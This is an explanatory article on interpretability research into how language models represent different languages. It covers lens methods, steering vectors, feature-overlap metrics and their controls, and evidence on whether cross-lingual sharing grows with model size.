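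Vectors built from English sentences worked best overall, even for output in another language. For example, an English vector was generally better than a French one for steering French text. If the models used concepts that were equally close to every language, the source language of the vector should not matter, so this result is evidence against the second view. The other two views both predict an advantage for English, so the result does not distinguish between them. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning they pointed in largely the same direction. This is consistent with a shared concept plus a smaller language-specific part.

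The English vectors may also have been better because these models handle English best, and a vector's quality depends on how well the model understands the sentences used to make it. Their tokenizers also split English words into fewer pieces. On the words in this study, Mixtral's tokenizer averages 1.3 tokens per word in English and 3.5 in Mandarin. A noisier Mandarin vector would steer less well even if the underlying concept were not tied to any language.

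A test with capital cities supports a split between fact and language. If the state for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language of the question, then blending the English and Dutch states should keep the first part intact:

α**h**(Dutch question) + (1 − α)**h**(English question) = **h**(Ottawa) + α**h**(Dutch) + (1 − α)**h**(English)

For most of the models, the blended states gave the right city about as often as the unblended ones, with an accuracy between those of the two languages. The two languages therefore seem to share the fact, but the models were more likely to answer in English than in the other language.

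### English as the default output

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing the connections between transcoder features instead of using a lens. In the antonym circuit, the shared features for "large" usually connected most strongly to English output words. Producing a word in another language depended more on additional features that promote a particular word in that language.

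The features that detect an English opening quotation mark unexpectedly promoted "large" mainly by suppressing other features, which hold "large" back and promote its equivalents in other languages. One of these suppressed features raises the scores of words for "large" in French and related languages and lowers them elsewhere, especially in English. English is therefore the default in the sense that Haiku tends to produce it when nothing redirects it. The researchers still describe the features as genuinely multilingual.

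Qian and Scherrer looked for the layer at which such a default takes effect by copying internal states from successful translation prompts into unsuccessful ones. To find out what the copied states contained, they compared four sources: a successful run on the same sentence, a successful run on a different sentence, the average of all successful runs, and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful runs, which they added to the existing state. Only the first contains the meaning of the sentence being translated, so if all four have the same effect, that effect cannot come from the meaning.

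In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, donors from prompts that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. At layer 15, they raised the score on chrF++, which compares a translation's characters and words with those of a reference, by 6 to 8 points. At layer 16, they raised it by 28 to 32 points, and all four kinds of donor usually switched the output to English.

The meaning of the sentence arrived one layer later, at layer 17. The test for this used pairs of prompts with the same target language, so the language could not switch. A donor with the right sentence beat one with the wrong sentence by only 0.4 points at layer 16, but by 4.4 points at layer 17. In a reading test with four answer options, accuracy with the right donor also rose sharply between these layers, from 22% to 71%, while accuracy with the wrong donor stayed around 26%, close to guessing.

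For most languages other than English, copying a state from one prompt into another began to switch the output language only at layers 22 to 24, and it succeeded less often than for English. Copying from a prompt that asked for Chinese into one that asked for Khmer produced Chinese in at most 44% of cases. The switch rarely worked between closely related languages, succeeding in 12% of cases for Norwegian Nynorsk into Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian into Russian. The same order appeared in two other models.

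| Model | Number of layers | English takes hold | Meaning takes hold | Specific target language takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The stages are less distinct in Llama 3.1. The switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, and a donor with the right sentence already has a slight advantage at layer 13.

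In these models, the signal for English takes effect before the meaning does and works equally well with an unrelated sentence. It therefore behaves more like a setting than like a literal pivot, in which the model would form an English version of the sentence and then translate it. Calling English a default is partly an interpretation, because the donors came from prompts that asked for English. The experiment directly shows only that a request for English takes hold in earlier layers than a request for Swedish or Russian. Qian and Scherrer also changed only the last position in the prompt, which shows what information is available there but not where the model computed it. The study cannot show whether the order of these effects changes with model size, because it tested only three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer.

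### Swapping words and languages with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens makes more precise interventions possible because it assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To exchange one concept for another, researchers measure how strongly the state points along the two directions, swap the two values, and leave everything else unchanged. If **V** is the matrix whose columns are the two directions and **V**⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which reads off the two values, then

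**c** = **V**⁺**h**

**h**′ = **h** + **V**(**c** swapped − **c**)

Swapping the English "big" for "long" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's Chinese answer from 大 to 长. In the middle layers of that prompt, the lens also showed the word "Chinese". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* interprets this as the model in some sense thinking in English while keeping track of which language to answer in.

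The swap shows that these directions help determine a Chinese answer, but it is weaker evidence that they are English. The lens labels each direction with the token it makes more likely, so a general direction for largeness would be labelled "big" if it promoted that token most strongly. The third view predicts such a general direction, and Haiku's features for "large" fit that description. To tell whether the directions are English or general, researchers would have to check whether the direction labelled 大 has the same effect on an English answer.

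The same kind of swap affected some tasks but not others on the eight passages whose language was never named. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
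| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two hardly changed. The model evidently represents the language of a passage in at least two forms. It uses one, a concept it can name, to answer questions, and another to control which language it writes in and to detect a sentence that does not belong. An English word in a lens may therefore reveal how the model reasons about a text but very little about how it produces the next Spanish word.

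When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and judged whether sentences were grammatical about as well as before. But its translations became much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The model seems to need these nameable concepts to carry meaning between languages, though it can read and write fluently without them.

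### The vocabulary objection

Both lenses can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, and vocabularies favour English. Of the words that Schut and colleagues tested, Mixtral's tokenizer keeps 65 of the 75 English words whole and none of the 64 Mandarin words. A lens that returns one token at a time can't show any of those Mandarin words whole, so the apparent preference for English might come from the lens.

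Wendler and colleagues partly addressed this objection by choosing words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, and English still came first in the translation and cloze tasks. In the repetition task, however, Chinese rose alongside English or faster. In the other languages, English rose first in this task too, and far fewer of the words were single tokens (55% in French, 43% in German and 13% in Russian). The detour through English thus seems smaller when a language has its own token for a word. The researchers suggest that having too few such tokens may itself force the model through a space biased towards English. In that case, tokenization would bias the model itself as well as distort the reading.

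Models trained mainly on another language provide a further check, because a logit lens that always favoured English should do so in them too. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) applied the lens to an English-dominated model, to similar models given further training in a second language, and to models trained from scratch on other language mixtures. According to Schut and colleagues' summary, Swallow, which had further training in Japanese, and LLM-jp, which was trained on Japanese and English from the start, were both centred on Japanese. The bias therefore follows the training data, and "English pivot" is too narrow a name for it. However, developers of Japanese models usually also include more Japanese tokens in the vocabulary, so the models in this comparison differ in both vocabulary and training data.

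The Jacobian lens may have its own bias. If most of the prompts it averages over are in English, the result will reflect how a concept influences English sentences more than how it influences Chinese ones. The lens also covers little of the model's internal state, because the few dozen lens directions that are meaningfully active at one time account for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

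A small share of the variation can still have a large effect. The researchers took 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, split it into the part that lens directions can express and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. Swapping the first part, which made up only about 10–15% of the direction, redirected the answer on 61% of the questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. For this kind of reasoning, the lens appears to capture the part that most affects the answer. It is uncertain whether it does so equally well for concepts with no short English name.

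A later addition, the template lens, removes the limit of one token. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's state at the end of those passages, **μ**ᵥᵥ, subtracted the average for all words, **μ**, and corrected for directions in which the state varies a lot anyway:

template for word *w* = (**Σ** + λ**I**)⁻¹(**μ**ᵥᵥ − **μ**)

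Here **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the state, **I** is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, but the Jacobian lens became much worse as the words grew longer. For example, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Using only the first tokens of the two names could not produce this change.

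Templates for the same concepts in several languages would allow a fairer comparison than single tokens do. But the template lens sometimes already produces the final answer in early layers, so, like the tuned lens, it could miss a stage where the model works in English.

The objection is weaker against evidence that does not depend on naming a token. Schut and colleagues judged their steering vectors by the sentences the models wrote, and English vectors still worked best. Haiku's stronger connections to English words came from its transcoder features. Qian and Scherrer identified the output language from the finished text, and in Gemma 3 the switch to English still began about eight layers before the rare switches to Swedish or Russian.

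## How overlap between languages is measured

Lenses and steering vectors test a few words or concepts at a time. To estimate how much of a whole model is shared between languages, researchers count active features or neurons over many texts and combine the counts into one score per layer or per model. The score depends on the texts, the feature dictionary and the definition of "active". Some of these choices can make a large model look more multilingual than a small one when it isn't.

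### Intersection over union

The simplest score is the one that Karne used to compare the Serbian, Russian and English sentences. If *A* is the set of features active on an English paragraph and *B* the set active on the French version, then

intersection over union = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no features. Suppose the English paragraph activates 400 features and the French one 350, with 250 in common. Then 400 + 350 − 250 = 500 features are active on at least one of the paragraphs, and the score is 250/500 = 0.50.

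Lindsey and colleagues applied this measure to paragraphs on a wide range of topics that Claude had translated into French and Chinese. They counted a feature if it was active anywhere in the paragraph and computed the score separately for each layer and each pair of languages. As a baseline, they computed the same score for unrelated paragraphs in each pair of languages. Anthropic's statement that shared circuitry increases with model scale is based on this measure.

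The baseline is necessary because unrelated texts overlap too. Some features respond to punctuation or to the start of a document, and others are active in both texts by chance. If each text activated a random share *p* of the dictionary, the expected score would be about *p*/(2 − *p*), which is 0.05 when a tenth of the features are active and 0.33 when half are. A model whose features are active more often therefore scores higher, even if none of the overlap reflects shared meaning. The score also can't reach 1 when the sets differ in size. If one text activates 400 features and the other 200, the maximum is 0.50.

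The dictionary can also change the score. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder may learn a single feature for largeness, or separate features for largeness in English and French text. Researchers call the second case feature splitting, and it tends to be more common in larger dictionaries. The table continues the invented example, with the same model throughout.

| Texts and dictionary | Active on English | Active on French | Active on both | Active on either | Score |
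|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 400 | 350 | 250 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated paragraphs | 400 | 350 | 120 | 630 | 0.19 |
| Translations, after 50 shared features split by language | 400 | 350 | 200 | 550 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated paragraphs, after 20 shared features split by language | 400 | 350 | 100 | 650 | 0.15 |
| Translations, after 50 English and 50 French features merge into 50 | 400 | 350 | 300 | 450 | 0.67 |

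The split lowers measured overlap even when the baseline is subtracted. Translations score 0.31 above unrelated paragraphs before the split and 0.21 above them afterwards. A coarse dictionary raises measured overlap because it merges features that the model may represent separately.

### Longer texts overlap more

Anthropic's researchers later noticed that their score rises with the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) considered two explanations in *Circuits Updates*. The extra overlap might come from features unrelated to the text's meaning, such as weak stray activations or features for position in the text. Or the model might represent the meaning more accurately as it processes more of the text, which would make its representations more similar across languages.

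To decide between these explanations, the researchers compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so length alone should make no difference. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, but when the comparison was repeated with unrelated paragraphs, they usually overlapped less. Stray activations that build up over a text should have raised the overlap between unrelated sentences too. The pattern fits a model that represents the particular subject more fully by the end of a text, which increases the overlap between translations and reduces it between unrelated texts.

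The team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The test shows that context increases overlap. It does not show how much of the original trend with length is due to context, because a longer text also gives each feature more chances to be active at least once. Comparisons between models therefore need texts of the same length. Even then, if a larger model needs less context to work out what a passage is about, its lead in overlap might be larger on short texts than on long ones.

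### A score for language and a score for meaning

Other researchers compare neurons directly and avoid dictionaries. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through models from the BLOOM and Llama-2 families. For each verse, they averaged every MLP neuron's activity over the tokens, joined the averages from all layers into one long vector, and scaled it to length 1. The similarity *S* of two verses is the cosine between their vectors. From these similarities they computed two scores:

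language score = average *S*(same language, different meaning) − average *S*(different language, different meaning)

meaning score = average *S*(different language, same meaning) − average *S*(different language, different meaning)

A high language score means that neuron activity depends strongly on the text's language. A high meaning score means that translations resemble each other more than unrelated verses in different languages do. Both formulas subtract the same quantity, so a change in that quantity affects both scores. The numbers below are invented.

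| | Same language, different meaning | Different language, same meaning | Different language, different meaning | Language score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Model B's language score is half of model A's, but only because all pairs of verses in different languages are more alike in model B, including unrelated ones. Model B is no better than model A at matching translations. Model C is better at matching them, although it separates languages as sharply as model A. A lower language score is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning unless the meaning score is also higher.

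Averaging over tokens makes these scores less sensitive to text length than counting every feature that is active anywhere in the text. But most neurons mix several features, so similar activity does not necessarily mean similar content. The verses are also an unusual sample, because Bible translations are widely available online and a model may have seen many of these verses side by side in training.

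#### Sets chosen to be different

Zeng and colleagues also looked for the neurons that matter most to each language. They calculated how much each neuron contributes to the similarity between verses in one language. A neuron belongs to that language's "key region" if this contribution is more than two standard deviations above the neuron's average over all the languages. With nine languages, as in their tests on BLOOM, no neuron can meet this threshold for two languages, because nine values can't include two that far above their own mean. The intersection over union of two key regions is therefore zero in any model.

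Switching these neurons off shows that neurons assigned to one language can still matter for others, even when the measured overlap is zero. In the BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, removing the Chinese region raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 47% for Chinese and by at most 7% for the other languages. Removing the Arabic region raised it by 309% for Arabic and by 47% to 109% for the other eight. Removing a random tenth of all neurons, slightly more than the Arabic region contains, raised it by only 10% to 13%.

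*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports a similar near-zero overlap between sets containing the top 2% of neurons for each language, in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The highest score for any pair was 0.0029. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.01, so the selection seems to favour neurons that distinguish a language from the others. Karne's much higher average of 0.39 for English and reworded Russian is compatible with this result because it applies the same formula to all the features active on a sentence, not just to those most associated with each language.

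### Comparing answers instead of features

A third approach asks which language's words a middle layer is closest to. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to read the probability of each answer choice, both in the language of the question and in English translation. They then took the logarithm of the ratio:

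log ratio = log( *p*(answer in the question's language) / *p*(answer in English) )

The log ratio is positive at layers where the answer in the question's language is more probable than its English translation, and negative where it is less probable. If a Swahili answer has a probability of 0.02 at some layer and its English translation has a probability of 0.08, the log ratio is log 0.25 = −1.39. If the probabilities at a later layer are 0.06 and 0.03, the log ratio is log 2 = 0.69.

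Answers are usually several tokens long, so the researchers score each token given the earlier tokens of the answer, then multiply the probabilities. This product tends to be smaller for longer answers. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give only 0.06. Lim and colleagues therefore normalise for length, because the raw product would favour English.

Lim and colleagues interpret a positive log ratio as a sign that the model works in a space specific to one language, but it is less direct evidence of this than they suggest. In a better model, a feature for largeness that is active in every language might promote the right Swahili word earlier. The log ratio would then rise while the overlap between active features stayed the same or increased. Their finding that larger models have higher log ratios therefore doesn't directly contradict a finding that larger models share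 more features.

The same study measures how far correct answers carry over between languages:

positive transfer from language 1 to language 2 = questions answered correctly in both / questions answered correctly in language 1

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 50 in Swahili, with 45 correct in both. Transfer from English to Swahili is 45/80 = 0.56, and transfer from Swahili to English is 45/50 = 0.90. This score also needs a baseline, because if the model's successes in the two languages were unrelated, transfer into Swahili would still equal its Swahili accuracy, 0.50. A larger model that answers more questions correctly will therefore show more transfer even if it shares no more knowledge between languages.

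### What can make two model sizes incomparable

Each model needs its own dictionary, because its residual stream has its own directions and often a different number of dimensions. A score such as intersection over union compares texts within one model, so it doesn't require matching features one to one between models. But each score depends on the dictionary used. If a small and a large model have dictionaries of the same size, and the large model has more to represent, its dictionary may be relatively coarse and inflate its overlap. Giving the large model a much bigger dictionary may split its features more and hide sharing.

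Karne tested the effect of dictionary size by analysing the same Gemma 3 model with 16,384 features and then with 16 times as many. Overlap was lower throughout with the larger dictionary, which Karne attributes to sparser activity. The shape of the curves over the layers and the ranking of script, wording, language and meaning hardly changed. Comparisons within one dictionary therefore look fairly robust, but the absolute level of overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the dictionary's size. For example, overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but the Llama model also had a different tokenizer and a dictionary that was trained differently and had twice as many features.

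The text used to train a dictionary also determines which features it contains. Lindsey and colleagues found that dictionaries trained only on the kind of text used in pretraining had very few features for refusing a request, a behaviour that models learn mostly in later training. A dictionary trained on little Chinese could similarly lack features for Chinese. Chinese text would then activate mainly general features, which would raise the measured overlap, or the dictionary would explain less of the model's state.

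The activation threshold matters most for features that respond more strongly in one language than another. If a feature reaches a strength of 1.1 on English text and 0.9 on the Chinese translation, it looks English-only at a threshold of 1 and shared at a threshold of 0.5. Karne's autoencoders learned a separate threshold for each feature. In one middle layer, about 22 features were active per text. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of theirs, so few were borderline. Another model's dictionary may have more borderline features.

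The tokenizer affects how many positions a text has and what each one contains. Gemma 3's tokenizer uses about 1.2 tokens per English word, 2.0 per Serbian word in Latin script and 2.3 in Cyrillic. Differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts. But Karne counted features only at the last token, and a measure that counts features active at any token could be more sensitive to token count. Models in the same family often share a tokenizer, so comparing sizes within a family is safer than comparing them across families.

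Results also depend on how researchers combine tokens and layers. When Karne took the maximum over all tokens, scores rose close to 1, and averaging over tokens gave scores that varied erratically from layer to layer. Only the last token clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. Reporting a model's best layer favours deep models, since more layers mean more chances for a high score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that a bound on this inflation of scores grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 32 layers to 80 would raise that term by about 12%, so the bias is modest.

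Width causes a larger problem for some methods that compare whole activation vectors. Gröger and colleagues show that a common family of similarity measures gives two unrelated sets of vectors a score above zero, and that this chance score grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of texts. The largest Llama-2 model has vectors with twice as many dimensions as the smallest, so its chance score would be about twice as high on the same texts. Measures based only on which texts are nearest neighbours avoid this problem. With *k* neighbours and *n* texts, their chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width.

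### Controls

Unrelated text is a fair baseline only if it resembles the translations in other respects. Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and script whose length differed by at most three words. Gröger and colleagues propose a more general method, which is to keep the texts and shuffle the pairing. Researchers recompute the score for many random pairings and find a threshold τ that chance would rarely exceed. They then rescale the observed score *s* so that anything below the threshold counts as zero and a perfect match still counts as 1:

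calibrated score = max(0, (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ))

If shuffled pairs in the invented example rarely scored above 0.22, subtracting 0.22 from both the observed 0.50 and the maximum of 1 would give a corrected score of 0.28/0.78 = 0.36. When researchers report the maximum score over layers, they should also take the maximum over layers for every shuffled pairing. This removes the advantage deep models get from having more layers to choose from. Shuffling corrects for chance, but it doesn't show whether a dictionary has split a shared feature.

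When researchers compare individual features, they need a separate control for rare ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two kinds of dictionary trained on the smallest Pythia model. It scored each feature in one dictionary by how much the inputs that activated it overlapped with those that activated its best match in the other. A score below 0.1 suggested a new feature. But random sets of inputs, each the same size as the set that activates a given feature, also routinely scored below 0.1. A low score between an English feature and a French one may therefore mean only that both are rare.

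A stricter control trains a whole dictionary on data in which language makes no difference. In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) studied parliamentary speech in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads sentences from all five languages together, computes one set of feature strengths for the group, and rebuilds each language's activations with a separate decoder. The length of a feature's direction in each decoder shows how much the feature contributes to that language. A feature counts as shared if its longest direction is at most four times its shortest, and as specific to one language if its longest is at least four times its second longest. For example, a feature with lengths of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 is shared, and one with lengths of 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 is specific.

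Bhatia and colleagues then train a null crosscoder with the same settings on sentences drawn at random from the combined data, so that the five inputs no longer correspond to languages. Any "specific" features it finds are artefacts of the method. They accept a split into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many specific features as the null one. For example, 600 specific features against 250 would pass, but 600 against 400 would fail. A failure means only that the method can't tell the languages apart, and the model may still represent them differently.

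They also check for splitting directly by testing whether the direction of each feature that looks specific helps explain activations in the other languages. If it does, they relabel the feature as shared. In the invented example, this could recover some of the 50 split features. The sentences in each group have similar lengths and broad topics but are not translations, so the method tests whether languages use the same features in general, rather than whether a particular meaning activates the same ones in each language.

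A single dictionary for several models would remove the differences between separately trained dictionaries. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) gave each of five models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, a pair of adapters that translate its activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and back. They trained one sparse autoencoder in that space. To handle different tokenizers, they compared the models only at points in the text where a token ended in all the models used to build the space.

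This setup has its own biases. Kim and colleagues included only models whose activations could already be matched to a reference model's with a simple linear map, and their training rewards similar representations of the same text. The common space also loses more of a wider model. When they added each model in turn to a space built from the other four, the space preserved about 97–98% of the variation in four of them but only 73% in OLMo-2-7B, the largest, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Comparing model sizes in such a space would leave out more of the large model than of the small one, and the missing part might include features specific to each language.

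## Whether overlap between languages grows with model size

The best-known evidence that larger models share more features between languages is a comparison of two models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was largest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet. Translations in those pairs have few tokens in common, so most of the extra overlap probably comes from meaning rather than spelling.

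Anthropic's summary doesn't name the other model, and Lindsey and colleagues describe it as "a smaller, less capable model". So it is unclear how much larger Haiku is, or whether it also learned from more text or a different mix of languages. Each model also needed its own dictionary, whose size and quality can change the count. Comparing only two models also can't show whether overlap rises steadily with size, levels off or jumps at some point. Other researchers have compared models of known size, with mixed results.

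### Features and neurons active on the same meaning

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a project that applies sparse autoencoders to Alibaba's Qwen models, compares Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B. The researchers listed the features most strongly associated with toxic text in each language, then computed the intersection over union of the lists for every pair of languages. In both models, the overlap was highest in the middle layers and varied across language pairs. The larger model's overlap was somewhat higher and more stable. Because the lists had a fixed length, the larger model could not score higher just by having more active features. The gain is modest, covers only one topic, and is much smaller than the doubling that Anthropic reports.

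Two years earlier, Zeng and colleagues had compared five BLOOM models, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the three sizes of Llama-2. In both families, their language score for neuron activity fell with model size and their meaning score rose, so activity for translations of the same verse became more alike relative to activity for unrelated verses. Training data can't explain the change in Llama-2, because Meta trained all three sizes on the same amount and mix of text. Translations stood out less clearly in Llama-2 than in BLOOM, a difference Zeng and colleagues attribute to Llama-2's mostly English training data.

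The number of layers might explain part of the trend. The scores combine all layers, and in the largest BLOOM model that Zeng and colleagues tested, the first and last layers are more specific to a language than the middle ones. If a deeper model had more middle layers, its overall score would rise even if no single layer matched translations better. This could affect the Llama-2 results, since those models range from 32 layers to 80. Comparing layers at the same relative depth would show how much of the trend comes from the number of layers.

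Zeng and colleagues also looked for the trend in the models' behaviour. The BLOOM models read a four-sentence story in one language and chose between two endings in English. In a Spanish example, a mother is on the phone while the dog covers the kitchen in mud and the children pester her, and the model chooses whether she is frustrated or calmed. Larger models chose correctly more often, but they also tend to understand stories better within a single language, so the gain may not come from a closer match between languages.

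Bogdanov and Huang found much less support for an effect of size. In their maths experiment, at most 128 autoencoder features could be active at a time, and they calculated how many of these were shared between two languages at each layer.

| Model | Parameters | Share of active features in common, across the layers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% |
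| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 13–51% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% |

In this sample, the amount of sharing between languages depended far more on the model family than on the number of parameters. Models of almost the same size range from hardly any sharing to nearly complete sharing. The two Qwen models have similar amounts of sharing, which rise with depth in much the same way, although one model is more than twice as large as the other. At the deepest layer tested, the smaller one shares more.

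The extreme values should be interpreted with some caution. Gemma shares about 90% of its active features even between different maths problems, so most of its overlap between languages isn't specific to what a problem means. The most consistently shared features across the five models respond to things like sentence-ending punctuation or a phrase that introduces the answer. Llama solved only 60 problems in all six languages and Phi only 63, compared with 202 for Qwen3-4B, so their autoencoders had much less data to learn from.

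The swapping experiment does show a difference between the two Qwen models. Bogdanov and Huang measured the disruption as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities don't change. With ordinary autoencoders, swapping values between languages caused a divergence of 0.008 to 0.046 per shared feature in the smaller model and 0.005 to 0.017 in the larger one, depending on the layer. Among layers where 15–20% of features were shared, the larger model's features were consistently more interchangeable. Yet the swaps changed the most likely next token about as often in both models (17–36% of cases in the smaller and 13–38% in the larger). Size may have affected how well shared features could replace each other here, but it didn't affect how many there were.

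### Where the shared parts are

Languages can also share the components that carry out a task. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject. In Spanish, for instance, "yo" ("I") goes with "meto" ("put") and "tú" ("you") with "metes". The researchers gave a model a prompt with one pronoun, replaced the output of a single head with its output from a prompt with the other pronoun, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other verb ending:

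recovery = (contrast after replacement − contrast before) / (contrast in the other prompt − contrast before)

The contrast is the difference between the logits of the two endings. A recovery of 1 means this head alone produces the whole difference, and 0 means it has no effect. Repeating the test for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in one language. The similarity of two languages is the correlation between their maps, ignoring whether each head helps or hinders.

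The main study covered 29 languages and six models. Among languages that mark person or number on the verb, the average correlation was 0.59. Languages without this marking, like Swedish and Chinese, were much less similar to the first group on a related measure that works for both. English marks agreement only in forms such as "speaks", and its map resembled those of the first group more closely when the prompt called for such a form. Sharing thus depended on whether two languages needed the same grammatical operation.

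Gidi and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing 12 models in 16 languages. The models were the five BLOOM sizes that Zeng and colleagues had studied, three sizes of Qwen2 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion, and one model each from the Llama-2 and Mistral families. Overlap did not consistently rise or fall with size. It rose in some families and levelled off or changed only modestly in others. Accuracy didn't explain the differences in overlap either, because languages and models with similar accuracy could still differ noticeably.

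This is evidence against a general rule, although only three families had more than one size and no model had more than 9 billion parameters. The method could also miss some sharing in large models. If several heads can perform the same computation, replacing them one at a time may have little effect, and two languages may rely on different heads from the same group. Their maps would then differ even though the computation was the same. The study also leaves out the MLPs, and it keeps only prompts that a model answered correctly, which excludes cases where a small model fails in one of the languages.

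Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, compared whole layers. They ran English sentences and their translations through each model and averaged every neuron's activity over the tokens of a sentence. For each neuron, they then computed the correlation between its activity on the English sentences and on the translations:

similarity of a layer = average of |correlation| over all its neurons

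They applied this measure to two families of language models. XLM-R, which learns by filling in missing words, has four sizes from 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters. XGLM, which predicts the next word, has five sizes from 564 million to 7.5 billion. In every model, the similarity between languages rose in the earlier layers and fell towards the end, where the model has to produce a word in a particular language. Researchers call this pattern "first align, then predict".

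The result shows that even small models represent different languages more similarly in their middle layers. The pattern is the same at every size, but the amount of sharing could still differ, since two curves can rise and fall together while one stays well above the other. The XGLM models also differ in more than parameter count, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. The 4.5-billion-parameter version was trained on 134 languages and the others on 30, and the largest model has 32 layers while the 2.9-billion version has 48.

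Del and Fishel also show that CKA, a widely used similarity measure, can badly mislead. They trained three small versions of XLM-R that differed only in how they rescale activations between steps. In one, CKA fell to around zero from the middle layer onwards. Yet after training on an English classification task, this version was as accurate in French as the other two, at 72%. Its deeper layers also matched more than half of the English sentences to the right French translation among 10,000 candidates. If a large model had this design and a small one did not, CKA would wrongly suggest that sharing disappears with size.

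### Distance from English

Lim and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. They used the logit lens to compare answers in the question's language with their English translations. In Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion, the English answer scored higher in the middle layers but lower again near the end. In Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, the answer in the question's language scored higher from layer 22 onwards, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion showed a similar trend. Lim and colleagues conclude that small models have to work in a shared space close to English, while large ones have enough capacity to work in separate spaces for individual languages.

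The number of parameters can't be the only cause of the change, because it occurs between 3 and 7 billion parameters in Qwen 2.5 but between 9 and 27 billion in Gemma 2. The models also differ in training. Alibaba tuned the Qwen models on instructions in many languages, and Google trained the largest Gemma 2 on more than six times as much text as the smallest.

Lim and colleagues also plotted the models' internal states for 50 reading questions in many languages, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the states for most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38, although those for some languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, stayed separate. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the states partly overlapped between layers 14 and 26 and then formed tighter clusters by language.

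Clusters by language do not rule out an increase in sharing. Suppose each state has one part for the question's meaning, which is shared across languages, and another for its language. If the meaning part grows from a strength of 3 in a small model to 4 in a large one, while the language part grows from 1 to 6, the plot would change from clusters by question to clusters by language even though the shared part had become stronger.

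The comparison with English words has a weakness too, because the prompt lists the answer options in the question's language and asks only for a letter. The model could therefore copy the text of an answer from the prompt, but not its English translation. Copying also removed English's lead over Chinese in Wendler and colleagues' repetition task. Larger models may simply be better at recognising text they could copy.

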